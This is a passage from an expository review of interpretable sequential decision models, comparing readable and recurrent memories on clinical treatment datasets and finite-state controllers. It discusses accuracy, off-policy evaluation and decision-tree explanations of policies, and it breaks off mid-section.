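Prototype models explain a decision by pointing to similar past cases, much as a doctor might recall an earlier patient. Ming and Qu (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, introduced the version for sequences. An RNN, here called the encoder, turns the history into a vector $e(h)$. The model compares this vector with a small set of stored ones, $p_1, \ldots, p_k$, and scores each likeness between 0 and 1:

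$$s_i = e^{-\lVert e(h) - p_i \rVert^2}.$$

For each possible output, the model multiplies each prototype's score by its weight for that output and adds up the results. Every few rounds of training, it replaces each prototype's vector with that of the nearest real case in the data, so that a person can look up the case. A penalty keeps the prototypes from resembling one another.

One example is a restaurant review that praises the pizza but complains of very slow service. The model classifies the review as negative because it resembles two negative prototypes. Its similarity to "good food but worst service" is 0.69, with a weight of 2.1, and its similarity to "service is really slow" is 0.30, with a weight of 1.1. Multiplying each similarity by its weight and adding the results gives a negative score of 1.78. An expert who finds a prototype unhelpful can replace it and retrain the model.

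Matsson and Johansson (2021), in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, used the design to model how doctors treat sepsis. They wanted a readable model because a standard off-policy evaluation had absurdly suggested that giving no patient any drugs would work better than what the doctors did, and the usual checks on the weights did not show where the calculation went wrong. Their model has ten prototypes, each the record of a real patient up to some point, and bases each prediction on the two most similar. The patient in one prototype received low doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure throughout, while the patient in another was treated more aggressively. A specialist can look at each prototype patient's chart, compare what doctors usually do in such a case with what a proposed policy would do, and judge whether the comparison makes sense.

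A specialist can see both charts and their similarity score of 0.69, but not which features produced the score. A doctor may find two patients alike because of their blood pressure, while the encoder groups them because of their previous doses. The formula for $s_i$ is simple, but it measures the distance between vectors produced by an RNN, so the similarity remains opaque. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this problem in a prototype model for images, where specially designed noise or JPEG compression artifacts could make the model match images to prototypes in ways that made no sense. An encoder for patient records could similarly pick up on quirks such as how often a hospital takes a measurement.

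*From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) tries to make the similarity scores in a model of digestive tract images easier to understand. It sorts the scores for each prototype into groups and labels the groups with words from "low" to "high". The labels help a reader who doesn't know whether 0.69 is a high score, but they don't show how the image resembles the prototype.

### Is a readable rule for the present enough?

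Deuschel and colleagues argue that the opaque network in their model can take any form without making the rules it produces less interpretable, and that such local rules are often enough to describe real behaviour.

The defence works for a doctor who wants to check one prediction. The model calculates the probability directly from its coefficients, so they show exactly which of today's measurements raised it and by how much. Post-hoc methods can only estimate this for an RNN.

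But a linear form alone does little to guarantee interpretability, because the network also sets the intercept. It could set every other coefficient to zero and make its whole prediction through the intercept. The model would then be an ordinary RNN whose explanation for each decision is a single number. A local rule explains a decision only to the extent that the decision depends on the named variables. In the antibiotics data, the largest difference between patients was in the intercept. Deuschel and colleagues compared the coefficients with the patients' histories and learned that the intercept reflected the previous day's prescription. This comparison was in effect a post-hoc study of their own network.

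It was a good one. They worked with exact coefficients and checked the result by training two ordinary models, one for patients who had received antibiotics the day before and one for those who had not. Each model looked like the average of the rules in its group. The match also suggests that much of the network's memory was a single yes-or-no fact, which an analyst could have given to a simpler model as a named input.

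Deuschel and colleagues also point out that in the global version the most recent observations almost always had the largest coefficients. This is weaker support than it seems, because the networks compute those coefficients from past data. Yesterday's prescription may be why today's creatinine has a large weight. In their simulation, the current observation is the only variable in the rule, yet most of its weight can come from four steps earlier.

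A harder test is whether an auditor can tell from the model why only one of two patients with the same measurements today gets the drug.

| Model | What the reader sees | What remains to be worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Poetree | different thresholds for the two patients | how each past led to its memory vector |
| Contextualized Policy Recovery, basic version | different coefficients | why the network wrote them |
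| Contextualized Policy Recovery, global version | different coefficients, and a contribution from each past visit | why the network wrote the coefficients |
| Prototype model | different similar patients | which features made them similar |

Since today's measurements are identical, the whole difference comes from the past, and a rule for the present can show only that a difference exists. Local readability is therefore enough for checking how a model uses new information, but not for explaining how it uses memory, which is the reason for having these models. Poetree with fixed leaves comes closest to explaining this, because a reader can follow the sequence of leaves back to the first visit.

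One response is to stop learning the memory. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, give ordinary decision trees a few named facts about the past, such as the last treatment and its outcome. They noticed that in rheumatoid arthritis the previous treatment dominates such a tree. It splits patients by their current drug near the top and then repeats many of the same questions under each one. They use two trees instead. The first gives the probability $p_s$ that the patient changes treatment, and the second gives the probability $q(k)$ of each new treatment $k$, once they have removed the current one and rescaled the rest:

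$$P(a_t = k) = \begin{cases} 1 - p_s & \text{if } k \text{ is the current treatment,} \\ p_s\, q(k) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a patient takes drug A and has a 20% chance of switching. If the second tree gives 0.5 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.2 to C, removing A and rescaling gives 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The final probabilities are 0.80 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.08 for C.

Every question in both trees is about something in the patient's record, so the auditor gets an answer in those terms, for example that one patient's last drug had failed. But the analyst has to decide beforehand which parts of the past to include as variables. A severe drug reaction ten years ago can affect the prediction only if the analyst included it.

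## How much accuracy does a readable memory cost?

In the broadest comparison on clinical records, replacing an RNN's memory with a list of named facts about the past barely lowered AUROC on three of four tasks and lowered it by about 0.01 on the fourth. Making the rule that acts on those facts readable sometimes reduced accuracy more.

### Is there a trade-off at all?

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She argues that when the data are structured and the variables have a natural meaning, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between complex models, such as deep neural networks, and simple ones, such as logistic regression. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors but is no more accurate than three if-then rules about age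 and past crimes. She also criticises a diagram from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises, because its axes have no units and its curve is not based on data.

Rudin adds that interpreting a model can help improve it. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and reprocessing it. Rudin accepts that some field might need a black box for high-stakes decisions, but says she has not come across such a field. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal that whoever deploys a black box should have to prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

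People who build readable models of decisions are less sure that readability and accuracy are compatible. Pace and colleagues write that a transparent description of behaviour often means sacrificing action matching, and Deuschel and colleagues write that existing models force a trade-off between accuracy and readability. Both groups say their own methods avoid this problem.

Rudin's claim does not directly cover histories, because a history isn't yet structured data in her sense. One patient may have three visits on record and another nine, but a logistic regression needs the same list of quantities for both. The result therefore depends on how well someone chooses those quantities.

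### Summarising a history by hand

Matsson and colleagues compared two common ways of summarizing a patient's past visits. Truncation keeps only the last few visits. Aggregation combines all the visits so far into one number per variable, such as the highest value, the mean or the sum. The table shows both methods applied to their example of a patient with rheumatoid arthritis. Disease activity is a clinical index, and higher values are worse. The drug rows show whether the patient had been taking each drug since the previous visit (1 for yes, 0 for no).

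| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 | Visit 5 | Last three | Highest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease activity | 4.7 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 7.2, 8.4, 9.1 | 10.5 | 39.9 |
| Cancer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Methotrexate | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| TNF inhibitor | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| JAK inhibitor | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

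The three-visit window no longer includes the peak of 10.5, and at the next visit it will also drop the record of cancer unless someone enters it again. Aggregation keeps both facts but not their order, so a reader who sees only the highest value can't tell that the disease has been getting worse since the third visit. Sums work well for counting treatments but are hard to interpret for measurements, since a total of 39.9 could come from four bad visits or ten mild ones.

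Either way, the memory is about as readable as it can be, because every number has a name and a doctor can check it against the chart.

### Four medical tasks

Matsson and colleagues tried eight representations of history, namely the full record and seven combinations of current observations, past treatments and aggregates. They used these to predict MRI scans for 1,605 ADNI patients, drug choices for 4,391 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for 20,932 patients with sepsis, and doses of fluids and sedatives for 7,977 intensive-care patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The arthritis task had eight kinds of therapy. In the two intensive-care tasks, doctors chose among 25 combinations of doses and could revise their choice every four hours.

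The table shows the average AUROC over five random splits of each dataset. The sums cover all visits so far.

| Model and input | ADNI scans | Arthritis | Sepsis | COPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, current observations | 0.562 | 0.617 | 0.821 | 0.779 |
| Logistic regression, previous treatment only | 0.539 | 0.947 | 0.880 | 0.929 |
| Logistic regression, both | 0.568 | 0.956 | 0.913 | 0.940 |
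| Logistic regression, both plus sums | 0.653 | 0.961 | 0.919 | 0.947 |
| Decision tree, both plus sums | 0.650 | 0.965 | 0.923 | 0.967 |
| Prototype model, full history | 0.667 | 0.962 | 0.949 | 0.962 |
| Recurrent tree (Poetree), full history | 0.628 | 0.900 | 0.770 | 0.819 |
| Contextualized Policy Recovery, full history | 0.687 | – | – | – |
| RNN, full history | 0.680 | 0.968 | 0.957 | 0.965 |

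Ignoring the past lowers accuracy substantially in every case. For arthritis, adding the previous treatment and the sums raises logistic regression's score from 0.617 to 0.961, which is 0.007 below the RNN. For COPD, a plain decision tree with the same inputs scores slightly higher than the RNN. Adding details of the two visits before the current one never changed the score of a tree or a logistic regression by more than 0.004.

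On the ADNI scans, logistic regression with sums, a readable model, was better calibrated than the RNN. Its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 for the RNN. Matsson and colleagues also tried a scorecard for this task, with at most seven terms and small whole-number points that a doctor could add up without a computer. Its AUROC of 0.637 was surprisingly close to those of the other models, but its probabilities were off by about 10 percentage points.

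### The memory or the rule?

Logistic regression has both a readable memory and a readable rule for acting on it, so these results combine the accuracy lost to each. The comparison included a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network with no memory of its own. Given the hand-made summary, the perceptron has a readable memory but an opaque rule, which makes it possible to separate the two losses. All the non-recurrent models below receive the last three visits plus the sums.

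| Memory and rule | ADNI scans | Arthritis | Sepsis | COPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both opaque (RNN) | 0.680 | 0.968 | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| Readable memory, opaque rule (perceptron) | 0.668 | 0.967 | 0.955 | 0.963 |
| Both readable (better of tree and logistic regression) | 0.654 | 0.964 | 0.926 | 0.968 |

Replacing the RNN's memory lowers accuracy by 0.012 on the ADNI scans and by 0.002 or less on the other tasks. Replacing the rule as well lowers it by a further 0.029 in sepsis, where the choice of dose probably depends on combinations of measurements that a linear formula misses. Rudin's claim therefore holds for memory on these four tasks and mostly holds for rules.

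Some of these rules are hard to read. Matsson and colleagues compared how well the models fit but did not judge how interpretable each one was. They allowed the ordinary trees for sepsis and COPD up to 15 levels, enough for thousands of leaves. By a rough count, a logistic regression for sepsis with the sums has 38 inputs and 25 possible treatments, or about 950 coefficients. Each coefficient concerns a named quantity, but there are too many for a doctor to read.

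The recurrent trees did worst. On sepsis they scored 0.770, below a logistic regression that doesn't use past observations. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.695 to 0.855, which suggests that training succeeded on some splits and failed on others. The comparison put the recurrent trees at a disadvantage, because they were limited to five levels, leaving 32 leaves to cover 25 treatments, while the ordinary trees could grow to 15 levels. However, these scores are for the full trees, not the simplified ones that people can read. The prototype models came much closer to the RNN, but they rely on an RNN for their memory.

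### What the sums count on the ADNI task

The ADNI scans are the only task where a summary of the whole past makes a large difference, and the size of the gain depends on the kind of summary. Logistic regression scores 0.568 with the current observations and the previous scan. Adding sums over the past raises the score to 0.653, while adding means (0.565) or the highest values (0.572) instead barely changes it.

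The likely reason is that the number of visits can be worked out from the sums, but not from the means or the highest values. A patient gets exactly one dementia rating per visit: normal, questionable or severe. After two questionable ratings and then a severe one, the sums are 0, 2 and 1, which add up to 3, the number of the current visit. The means are 0, 0.67 and 0.33, which add up to 1, as they do at every visit.

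ADNI scans patients on a schedule, so any model that can count visits, including an RNN, can learn part of that schedule without remembering anything about the patient. This fits a result from Deuschel and colleagues, whose separate logistic regressions for each set of conditions at each time step, with no other memory, reached 0.71, close to their RNN's 0.72. Nobody seems to have given a simple model the visit number to see how much of the advantage of remembering is left. Until someone does, the gap of 0.012 between the named summary and the RNN is poor evidence that doctors' decisions depend on something the summary leaves out.

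### High averages and hard decisions

In arthritis, the previous treatment alone gives an AUROC of 0.947, even though it contains no information about how the patient is doing. It works because most patients stay on the same drug. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (Matsson, 2025), a doctoral thesis that collects this line of work, includes a tree in which patients changed treatment at 11% of the visits after the first. Predicting that the treatment will stay the same is therefore right at about nine in ten of these visits, but wrong whenever the doctor made a change.

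When Matsson and colleagues scored decision trees on those visits alone, the AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.65, depending on the tree's inputs and size, compared with about 0.96 for similar trees over all visits. They trained 500 trees for each representation and kept the best of each size. To get close to the best score, a tree needed the current observations, the previous treatment, the aggregated history and around 30 leaves. A tree given only the previous treatment can't grow past about ten leaves, because it has nothing else to split on.

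They also compared an RNN at these visits with a logistic regression that used only the current observations and the previous treatment. The two mostly predicted the same new drug, but the logistic regression tended to confuse a less common option (a biologic other than a TNF inhibitor, combined with an older drug) with more common therapies. Mistakes about rare treatments barely change an average over all visits, but they may be just the cases an auditor wants to look at.

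The same thing happens in sepsis. Matsson and colleagues grouped patients by how fast their NEWS2, a standard warning score based on vital signs, was changing. They then measured how far logistic regression fell behind the prototype model with the full history.

| Input to logistic regression | Improving fast | Fairly stable | Worsening fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous treatment only | −10.5% | −7.1% and −6.7% | −9.2% |
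| Previous treatment and current observations | −3.6% | −3.9% and −4.0% | −3.2% |
| The same for the last three steps, plus sums | −2.3% | −2.9% and −2.9% | −2.1% |

The stable column combines two groups, one whose scores fall slightly and one whose scores rise slightly. A model given only the last dose loses the most accuracy when the patient's condition is changing quickly, since that is when doctors adjust the dose. When the model is also given the current measurements, it loses no more accuracy on these patients than on others.

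The previous dose also becomes a better predictor as the stay goes on. In the first hours of sepsis it is a very poor guide, and at the first step it can't help at all if, as the data preparation suggests, the missing earlier dose is recorded as zero for everyone. Late in the stay it predicts almost as well as the full history, perhaps because patients have stabilised and doctors repeat what they did four hours before. A model with good average accuracy may therefore have learned to predict mainly the late part of the stay. Matsson and colleagues suggest building models that depend explicitly on the stage of treatment.

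### Why published scores disagree

The ADNI scan task has become a standard test, but its published results are inconsistent. The table gives the AUROC that four groups reported for the same kinds of model.

| | Hüyük and colleagues | Pace and colleagues | Deuschel and colleagues | Matsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,737 | 1,625 | 1,605 | 1,605 |
| Interpole | 0.60 | 0.44 | copied | – |
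| Poetree | – | 0.62 | copied | 0.63 |
| Decision tree without memory | – | 0.53 | – | 0.54 |
| Logistic regression | – | – | 0.66 | 0.56 to 0.66 |
| Contextualized Policy Recovery | – | – | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| RNN | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Interpole scored 0.60 when Hüyük and colleagues tested it and 0.44 when Pace and colleagues ran it again. The second score is worse than guessing, and reversing the model's predictions would give 0.56. The reported uncertainty is 0.04 for both scores, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. The two groups may have given the model different information. In the notation of Hüyük and colleagues, the doctor acts first and sees that visit's results afterwards, so Interpole apparently predicts each scan without the day's dementia rating, which Poetree does see. Getting the best results from a rival's method is also hard, particularly when those results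 can depend on its starting values.

Deuschel and colleagues copied both of Interpole's scores and Poetree's 0.62 from the earlier papers, which they acknowledge in footnotes. They did not run either method on their own data because they considered the methods too task-specific or had no access to the code. They compared these scores with 0.66 for their own logistic regression and concluded that a single logistic regression outperforms all the earlier readable policies. But the scores come from different selections of patients, and the RNN's score also rose, from about 0.60 in the earlier papers to 0.72 in theirs, so something about the data or the scoring had made the task easier for every model.

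The logistic regression results show how much the set-up matters. Deuschel and colleagues say the inputs for this task are the current dementia rating and the result of the previous scan. Matsson and colleagues gave their logistic regression those two inputs plus age, education and a few others, for the same number of patients, and it scored 0.568. It reached 0.65 only with the sums. The two papers' scores for practically the same model differ by 0.09, which is more than most of the differences between methods that they report. The direct comparison by Matsson and colleagues is firmer evidence for the same conclusion. On the same splits, logistic regression with sums scored 0.653 and the recurrent tree scored 0.628, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

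Inputs can matter more than methods, too. When Deuschel and colleagues added age and gender, their own model rose from 0.72 to 0.763.

The antibiotics task has a similar history. Pace and colleagues reported 0.68 for Poetree, 0.65 for Interpole, 0.67 for an RNN and 0.50 for a tree without memory. Deuschel and colleagues later reported 0.82 for Contextualized Policy Recovery and 0.57 for logistic regression. Their RNN scored 0.83, which is 0.16 higher than the earlier RNN, so the improvement was not limited to readable models. They used nearly the same patients (4,195 instead of 4,222) and one measurement fewer. One possible reason for the higher scores is that Poetree, as Pace and colleagues describe it, uses measurements and its own memory but not the doctor's prescription from the day before. Contextualized Policy Recovery does use past prescriptions, and the strongest pattern Deuschel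 and colleagues found with it was that prescriptions depended on whether the patient had antibiotics the day before.

A comparison within the newer paper is more trustworthy. The version of Contextualized Policy Recovery that explains only the current day scored 0.82. The version that adds up a contribution from every past day scored 0.79 or 0.80, so making the whole past readable lowered the score by 0.02 to 0.03.

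### Reading a tree to improve it

Matsson and colleagues developed the two-tree model of arthritis treatment (one tree for whether to switch, one for what to switch to) after noticing repetition in an ordinary tree, so it is a small example of the gain Rudin describes. They also tried adding a third tree for the first decision in each record, because first choices are more predictable, with most patients starting on a TNF inhibitor. The table gives averages over 50 splits.

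| Model | Arthritis: AUROC | Arthritis: calibration error | Sepsis: AUROC | Sepsis: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | 0.920 | 2.7% | 0.869 | 0.4% |
| Two trees | 0.928 | 2.6% | 0.860 | 0.5% |
| Two trees and one for the first decision | 0.949 | 1.3% | 0.868 | 0.5% |
| RNN | 0.918 | 2.4% | 0.881 | 0.5% |

In arthritis, the readable model beat the RNN by 0.031 and its probabilities were better. In sepsis the split did not help, and the RNN stayed ahead. Sepsis patients receive fluids and drugs continuously, so "keep or switch" is not a natural way to describe the doctor's decision. The sepsis scores are also lower than in the earlier comparison, where the RNN reached 0.957. This time the records covered only the first 24 hours instead of up to 72, which removes many of the later steps, where repeating the last dose is usually right. (The selection of patients was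 different as well.)

The switching tree is easy to summarise. Matsson reports that patients on older, conventional drugs switched at 33% of visits, or 46% if their disease activity was high. Patients on no drug for their arthritis started one at 38% of visits. For everyone else the rate was about 7%. A rheumatologist could question any of these rates, which is hard to do with an RNN's score of 0.918.

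### One hour of memory in intensive care

Some decisions are not recorded. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues, 2026) studies 78 children on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. The children were 4.7 years old on average, and each record lasted about 215 hours. Every hour, the model receives 48 values: the current level of 23 measurements, the change in each since the previous hour, the type of support, and whether the machine is connected.

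The model's only memory is those hourly changes. The researchers assume that the current values and changes contain everything relevant about the past, because modelling full histories would be intractable and likely to overfit with so few patients. They did not test this assumption against a model with a longer memory, so we can't tell from the study how much accuracy is lost by leaving out the earlier history.

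Like the arthritis trees, their model first predicts whether something changes and then in which direction. To learn the rule, they compared a multilayer perceptron, XGBoost (a sum of 200 small trees) and TabPFN, a neural network trained beforehand on many artificial tables. They tested on one child at a time after training on the other 77. TabPFN did best overall on measures that give rare actions as much weight as common ones, and its probabilities were clearly the best calibrated. The best version of the model therefore combines a readable memory with a rule that people can't read. To find where its predictions differ from the clinicians' actions, the researchers fitted trees of at most three levels to its errors. One region identified by these trees covers 986 hours in which the oxygen concentration was above 36% and had changed little. The average gap there between the model's probability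 and what the clinicians did was 0.11.

The labels are a bigger worry than the memory. Since nobody recorded the interventions, the researchers inferred them from changes within an hour, such as a shift of more than 25 mmHg in blood oxygen pressure or more than 10 percentage points in the oxygen concentration of the gas. Staff set the gas concentration, but the child's blood oxygen can change without anyone adjusting the machine. It tends to fall after an unusually high reading, so a model that appears to predict the doctors' decisions could score well by predicting the child's physiology instead.

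### Coarse histories and the value of new policies

A small loss of fit can become a large problem in off-policy evaluation, because the model of current practice, $\hat{\pi}_b$, enters each patient's weight through the product

$$\prod_{t} \frac{1}{\hat{\pi}_b(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

If a model assigns the recorded treatment a probability of 0.8 at each of ten steps, the product of the inverse probabilities is about 9. At 0.7, it is about 35. Matsson and colleagues calculated the median of this product over ten stages of arthritis treatment. It grew much faster for models that used only the previous treatment, or only that and the current observations, than for a model that also used the aggregated history. The three models had almost the same AUROC, at 0.947, 0.956 and 0.961 respectively.

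Large products tend to come with very uneven weights, and then a few patients decide the result. The effective sample size measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of patient $i$. With a hundred patients of whom one has weight 100 and the others weight 1, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 4.

A coarse history can also bias the estimate, and adding more patients won't remove the bias. If the history omits an old drug reaction that both made doctors less likely to prescribe the drug and indicated a worse outlook, the drug looks better than it is, because the patients who received it were healthier to begin with.

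### Policies built from common practice

Because of these difficulties, Matsson and colleagues stay close to what doctors already do, an approach they call pragmatic policy development. They fit readable trees to current practice and recommend the most common treatment in each leaf. A looser version samples from the $k$ most common treatments in proportion to how often doctors use them. Another version uses whichever of those $k$ treatments has the best average outcome in that leaf. The new policy is as readable as the trees it comes from.

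They compared these policies with four from reinforcement learning, which uses recorded outcomes to estimate the best treatments. For arthritis, a policy's value is 10 minus the average disease activity at the next visit, where 10 is the border between low and moderate activity. For sepsis, survival counts as 100 and death as −100.

| Policy | Arthritis: value | Arthritis: effective sample | Sepsis: value | Sepsis: effective sample |
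|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| One of the three most common | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning (four methods) | −1.8 to 0.0 | 3 to 7 | 67.3 to 89.3 | 2 to 19 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

The last row is the strongest reason to treat these estimates with caution. The estimate there is that choosing treatments at random would save 99% of sepsis patients, compared with the 86% their doctors saved, but it is based on the equivalent of fewer than two patients. The reinforcement learning policies have hardly more data behind them, so their high values in sepsis mean very little. The same is true of the policy that picks the best outcome.

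The estimate for always giving the most common treatment uses far more data. In arthritis, this policy would lower disease activity per visit from 11.1 to an estimated 9.3, and the middle half of the estimates over the 50 splits (0.4 to 0.8) is far from current practice. In sepsis, it would raise survival from 86% to 87%, but the middle half of the estimates (66.8 to 82.9) includes current practice. Choosing among the three most common treatments gives a similar value with an effective sample ten times as large.

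The arthritis result may still be too optimistic. If the policy always recommends the most common treatment, any patient who ever received something else gets zero weight in the estimate. The most common treatment is usually the one the patient is already on, so the remaining patients are largely people who never had to switch, and people rarely switch from a drug that works. The weights correct for this only if the trees contain the reasons for switching. The trees include disease activity but not side effects missing from the registry, and Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded factors like these could affect their estimates.

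## Can an existing policy be rewritten with a readable memory?

A model of doctors' decisions has to reconstruct a policy from a limited set of records. Policies computed by a planning program, or learned by a neural network through trial and error, are easier to study because researchers can run them on any history and see the resulting action. They can compare a readable version with the original as often as they like, and can sometimes make the two match exactly.

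### A mouse with two memory states

A finite-state controller is a policy whose memory is one of a fixed number of nodes. One rule gives the action for the current node $n$ and observation $z$. Another gives the next node $n'$ once the next observation $z'$ has arrived:

$$a = \mathrm{act}(n, z), \qquad n' = \mathrm{next}(n, z, z').$$

*Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a mouse in a maze. The maze is a five-cell corridor with three arms leading down from its left end, middle and right end. Cheese lies at the bottom of the middle arm and traps at the bottom of the other two. The mouse starts partway down one of the arms and senses only the walls around it, so cells with the same walls look the same. The three possible starting cells all look "blue", and the two plain stretches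 of corridor both look "yellow". The left corner (green), middle junction (white) and right corner (cyan) each look different from every other cell.

No fixed response to blue will do. Moving down leads to a trap from two of the three arms, and moving up never reaches the cheese. The controller solves this with two nodes:

| The mouse sees | Move in node 0 | Move in node 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue (an arm) | up | down |
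| Yellow (plain corridor) | left | right |
| Cyan (right corner) | left | – |
| Green (left corner) | – | right |
| White (middle junction) | – | down |

The mouse starts in node 0 and switches to node 1 when it reaches green or white. From the left arm, it moves up to green, switches, goes right twice to the junction and then down twice to the cheese. From the right arm, it moves up to cyan, goes left twice, switches at the junction and goes down twice.

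Node 1 therefore means "the mouse has already been at the left corner or the junction". In that node, yellow can only be the left stretch of corridor and blue can only be the middle arm. A full belief would contain more. At cyan, for example, the mouse could know exactly where it is, but the controller doesn't record this because going left until the junction works anyway.

### Small diagrams with large tables

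A diagram of the mouse's controller shows only two nodes and an arrow, but Azeem and colleagues point out that such diagrams leave out most of the policy. Each node stands for a table of actions with a row for every observation, and each arrow stands for a switching table that lists all the observations that trigger it. The switching tables are usually the bigger problem, because a switch can depend on both the current and the next observation, which may require a row for every pair. In avoid, one of their grid problems, the controller has only three nodes, but its switching tables have 240,418 rows.

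Their remedy is to replace the tables with decision trees, one for actions and one for switching in each node:

1. List every observation in the node with its action, and every pair of observations with the next node.
2. Find the yes-no question that best sorts the list. This is the question that leaves the lowest total entropy in the two resulting parts, where the entropy of a part is $-\sum_y p_y \log p_y$ and $p_y$ is the share of its rows with answer $y$.
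3. Repeat the search within each part until all its rows have the same answer.

The table is the whole policy, so the finished tree, which fits every case in the table, reproduces the policy exactly. In machine learning, a tree that fits every training case usually predicts new cases badly, but here there are no new cases to predict.

The switching rule in the mouse's node 0 illustrates the procedure. Blue, cyan and yellow mean "stay", while green and white mean "switch". The best first question is whether the mouse can go right, which separates blue and cyan from the rest. Asking whether it can go down then separates yellow from green and white. The list of colours can therefore be replaced by a rule about the maze, which is to switch when the mouse reaches a cell with exits to the right and downwards.

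Azeem and colleagues shrink some controllers further with skip transitions, which apply to policies that a program builds backwards from the goal, adding a node each round. A new node may need to pass control to any earlier one, so a controller with ten nodes can have $9 + 8 + \cdots + 1 = 45$ combinations of node and destination. With skip transitions, each node either keeps control or passes it to the node just before it, which reduces the number of combinations to 18. However, a jump from node 9 to node 2 becomes seven handovers, and a reader has to follow them all.

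### How much smaller are the trees?

Azeem and colleagues tested two sets of problems. In the first set, of 11 problems, the switching trees had on average 13.5 times fewer nodes than the tables had rows, and the action trees had 1.7 times fewer. Skip transitions raised these ratios to 16.4 and 1.9. The table below gives results for some of these problems without skip transitions.

| Problem | Controller nodes | Action rows | Action tree nodes | Switching rows | Switching tree nodes |
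|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle (6 × 6 grid) | 7 | 22 | 9 | 24 | 9 |
| Refuel (6 × 6 grid) | 5 | 50 | 39 | 555 | 45 |
| Rocks | 52 | 627 | 740 | 22,634 | 3,578 |
| Avoid (larger version) | 3 | 634 | 233 | 240,418 | 7,927 |
| Evade (larger version) | 30 | 1,085 | 758 | 477,329 | 9,226 |

The problems with the largest reductions still have trees that are too large to read. In one, the trees have 9,226 nodes, even though they are 52 times smaller than the table. In the rocks problem, the trees are larger than the table. A tree of yes-no questions with a separate leaf for every row has almost twice as many nodes as the table has rows, so trees save space only when many observations lead to the same answer.

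In the second set of 29 problems, the average reductions were 5.5-fold for switching and 1.7-fold for actions. Three controllers with only one node inflate the switching average. They never switch, so a table with up to 4,912 rows, all meaning "stay", shrinks to a single leaf. Without them, the average is about 3.8-fold.

### A rover that drives in circles

In the refuelling problem, a rover starts in the north-west corner of a 6 × 6 grid with eight units of fuel. It has to reach the south-east corner without running out of fuel or entering a bad cell near the goal. Each move uses one unit, and the ground is slippery, so the rover sometimes moves two cells instead of one. It can refuel at certain cells, including the starting corner and cell (3, 3). It cannot see its coordinates and senses only which directions are open, roughly how much fuel it has, and whether it is at a refuelling station,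 the start, the goal or the bad cell.

The original controller has 50 action rows and 555 switching rows. Azeem and colleagues could read from the trees for its first node that the rover goes south, then east, then north until it meets a wall, then west until it meets a wall, and refuels whenever it can. After the rover refuels at (3, 3), the controller switches to another node, and the rover drives south to the edge and then east to the goal.

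These rules are complete and correct, but they don't explain why a rover with a goal in the south-east keeps driving north and west. It returns to the corner to refuel and try again unless, by luck, it slips on both the southward and the eastward move and lands on (3, 3), two cells from the corner in each direction. A reader has to work this out from the map.

Azeem and colleagues admit that although a reader could easily turn the trees into English sentences that described the policy completely, those sentences were not yet an intuitive explanation. Someone still had to condense "first south, then east, then north, then west" into "we are going in circles". The researchers could do this by hand in every case they studied, whereas they gained no such insight from the original tables. However, they were judging their own understanding, and elsewhere they use the size of the trees as a stand-in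 for how explainable a policy is.

In a model of heart disease treatment, the trees are clear at first. The policy starts with an electrocardiogram, chooses further tests or medication according to the result, and considers an invasive procedure only after a positive stress test. At later nodes, the choices between treatments are random, because the program that computed the policy explores only part of the problem and fills in random choices where it stops. The trees reproduce these choices faithfully, but there is no medical reason for them.

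### Turning a neural network into a state machine

The mouse's controller was a state machine from the start, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning usually has an RNN for its memory. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, convert such a policy into a state machine in five steps:

1. Run the trained RNN and record its memory vectors and the features it computes from each observation.
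2. Train two small networks, one for memories and one for observations, to compress each vector into a code whose entries can only be −1, 0 or 1, and then rebuild the vector from the code.
3. Insert these networks into the RNN, so that everything it remembers or observes passes through a code. If performance drops, train the combined network to match the original action probabilities.
4. Run the result, and record which codes occur and which follow which. Each memory code becomes a node.
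5. Merge nodes that are interchangeable, meaning that the same later observations always lead to the same actions.

On artificial tasks where the smallest possible machine was known, the method recovered that machine in all but one of 12 settings. Results on Atari games varied by game. The ranges below cover four code sizes.

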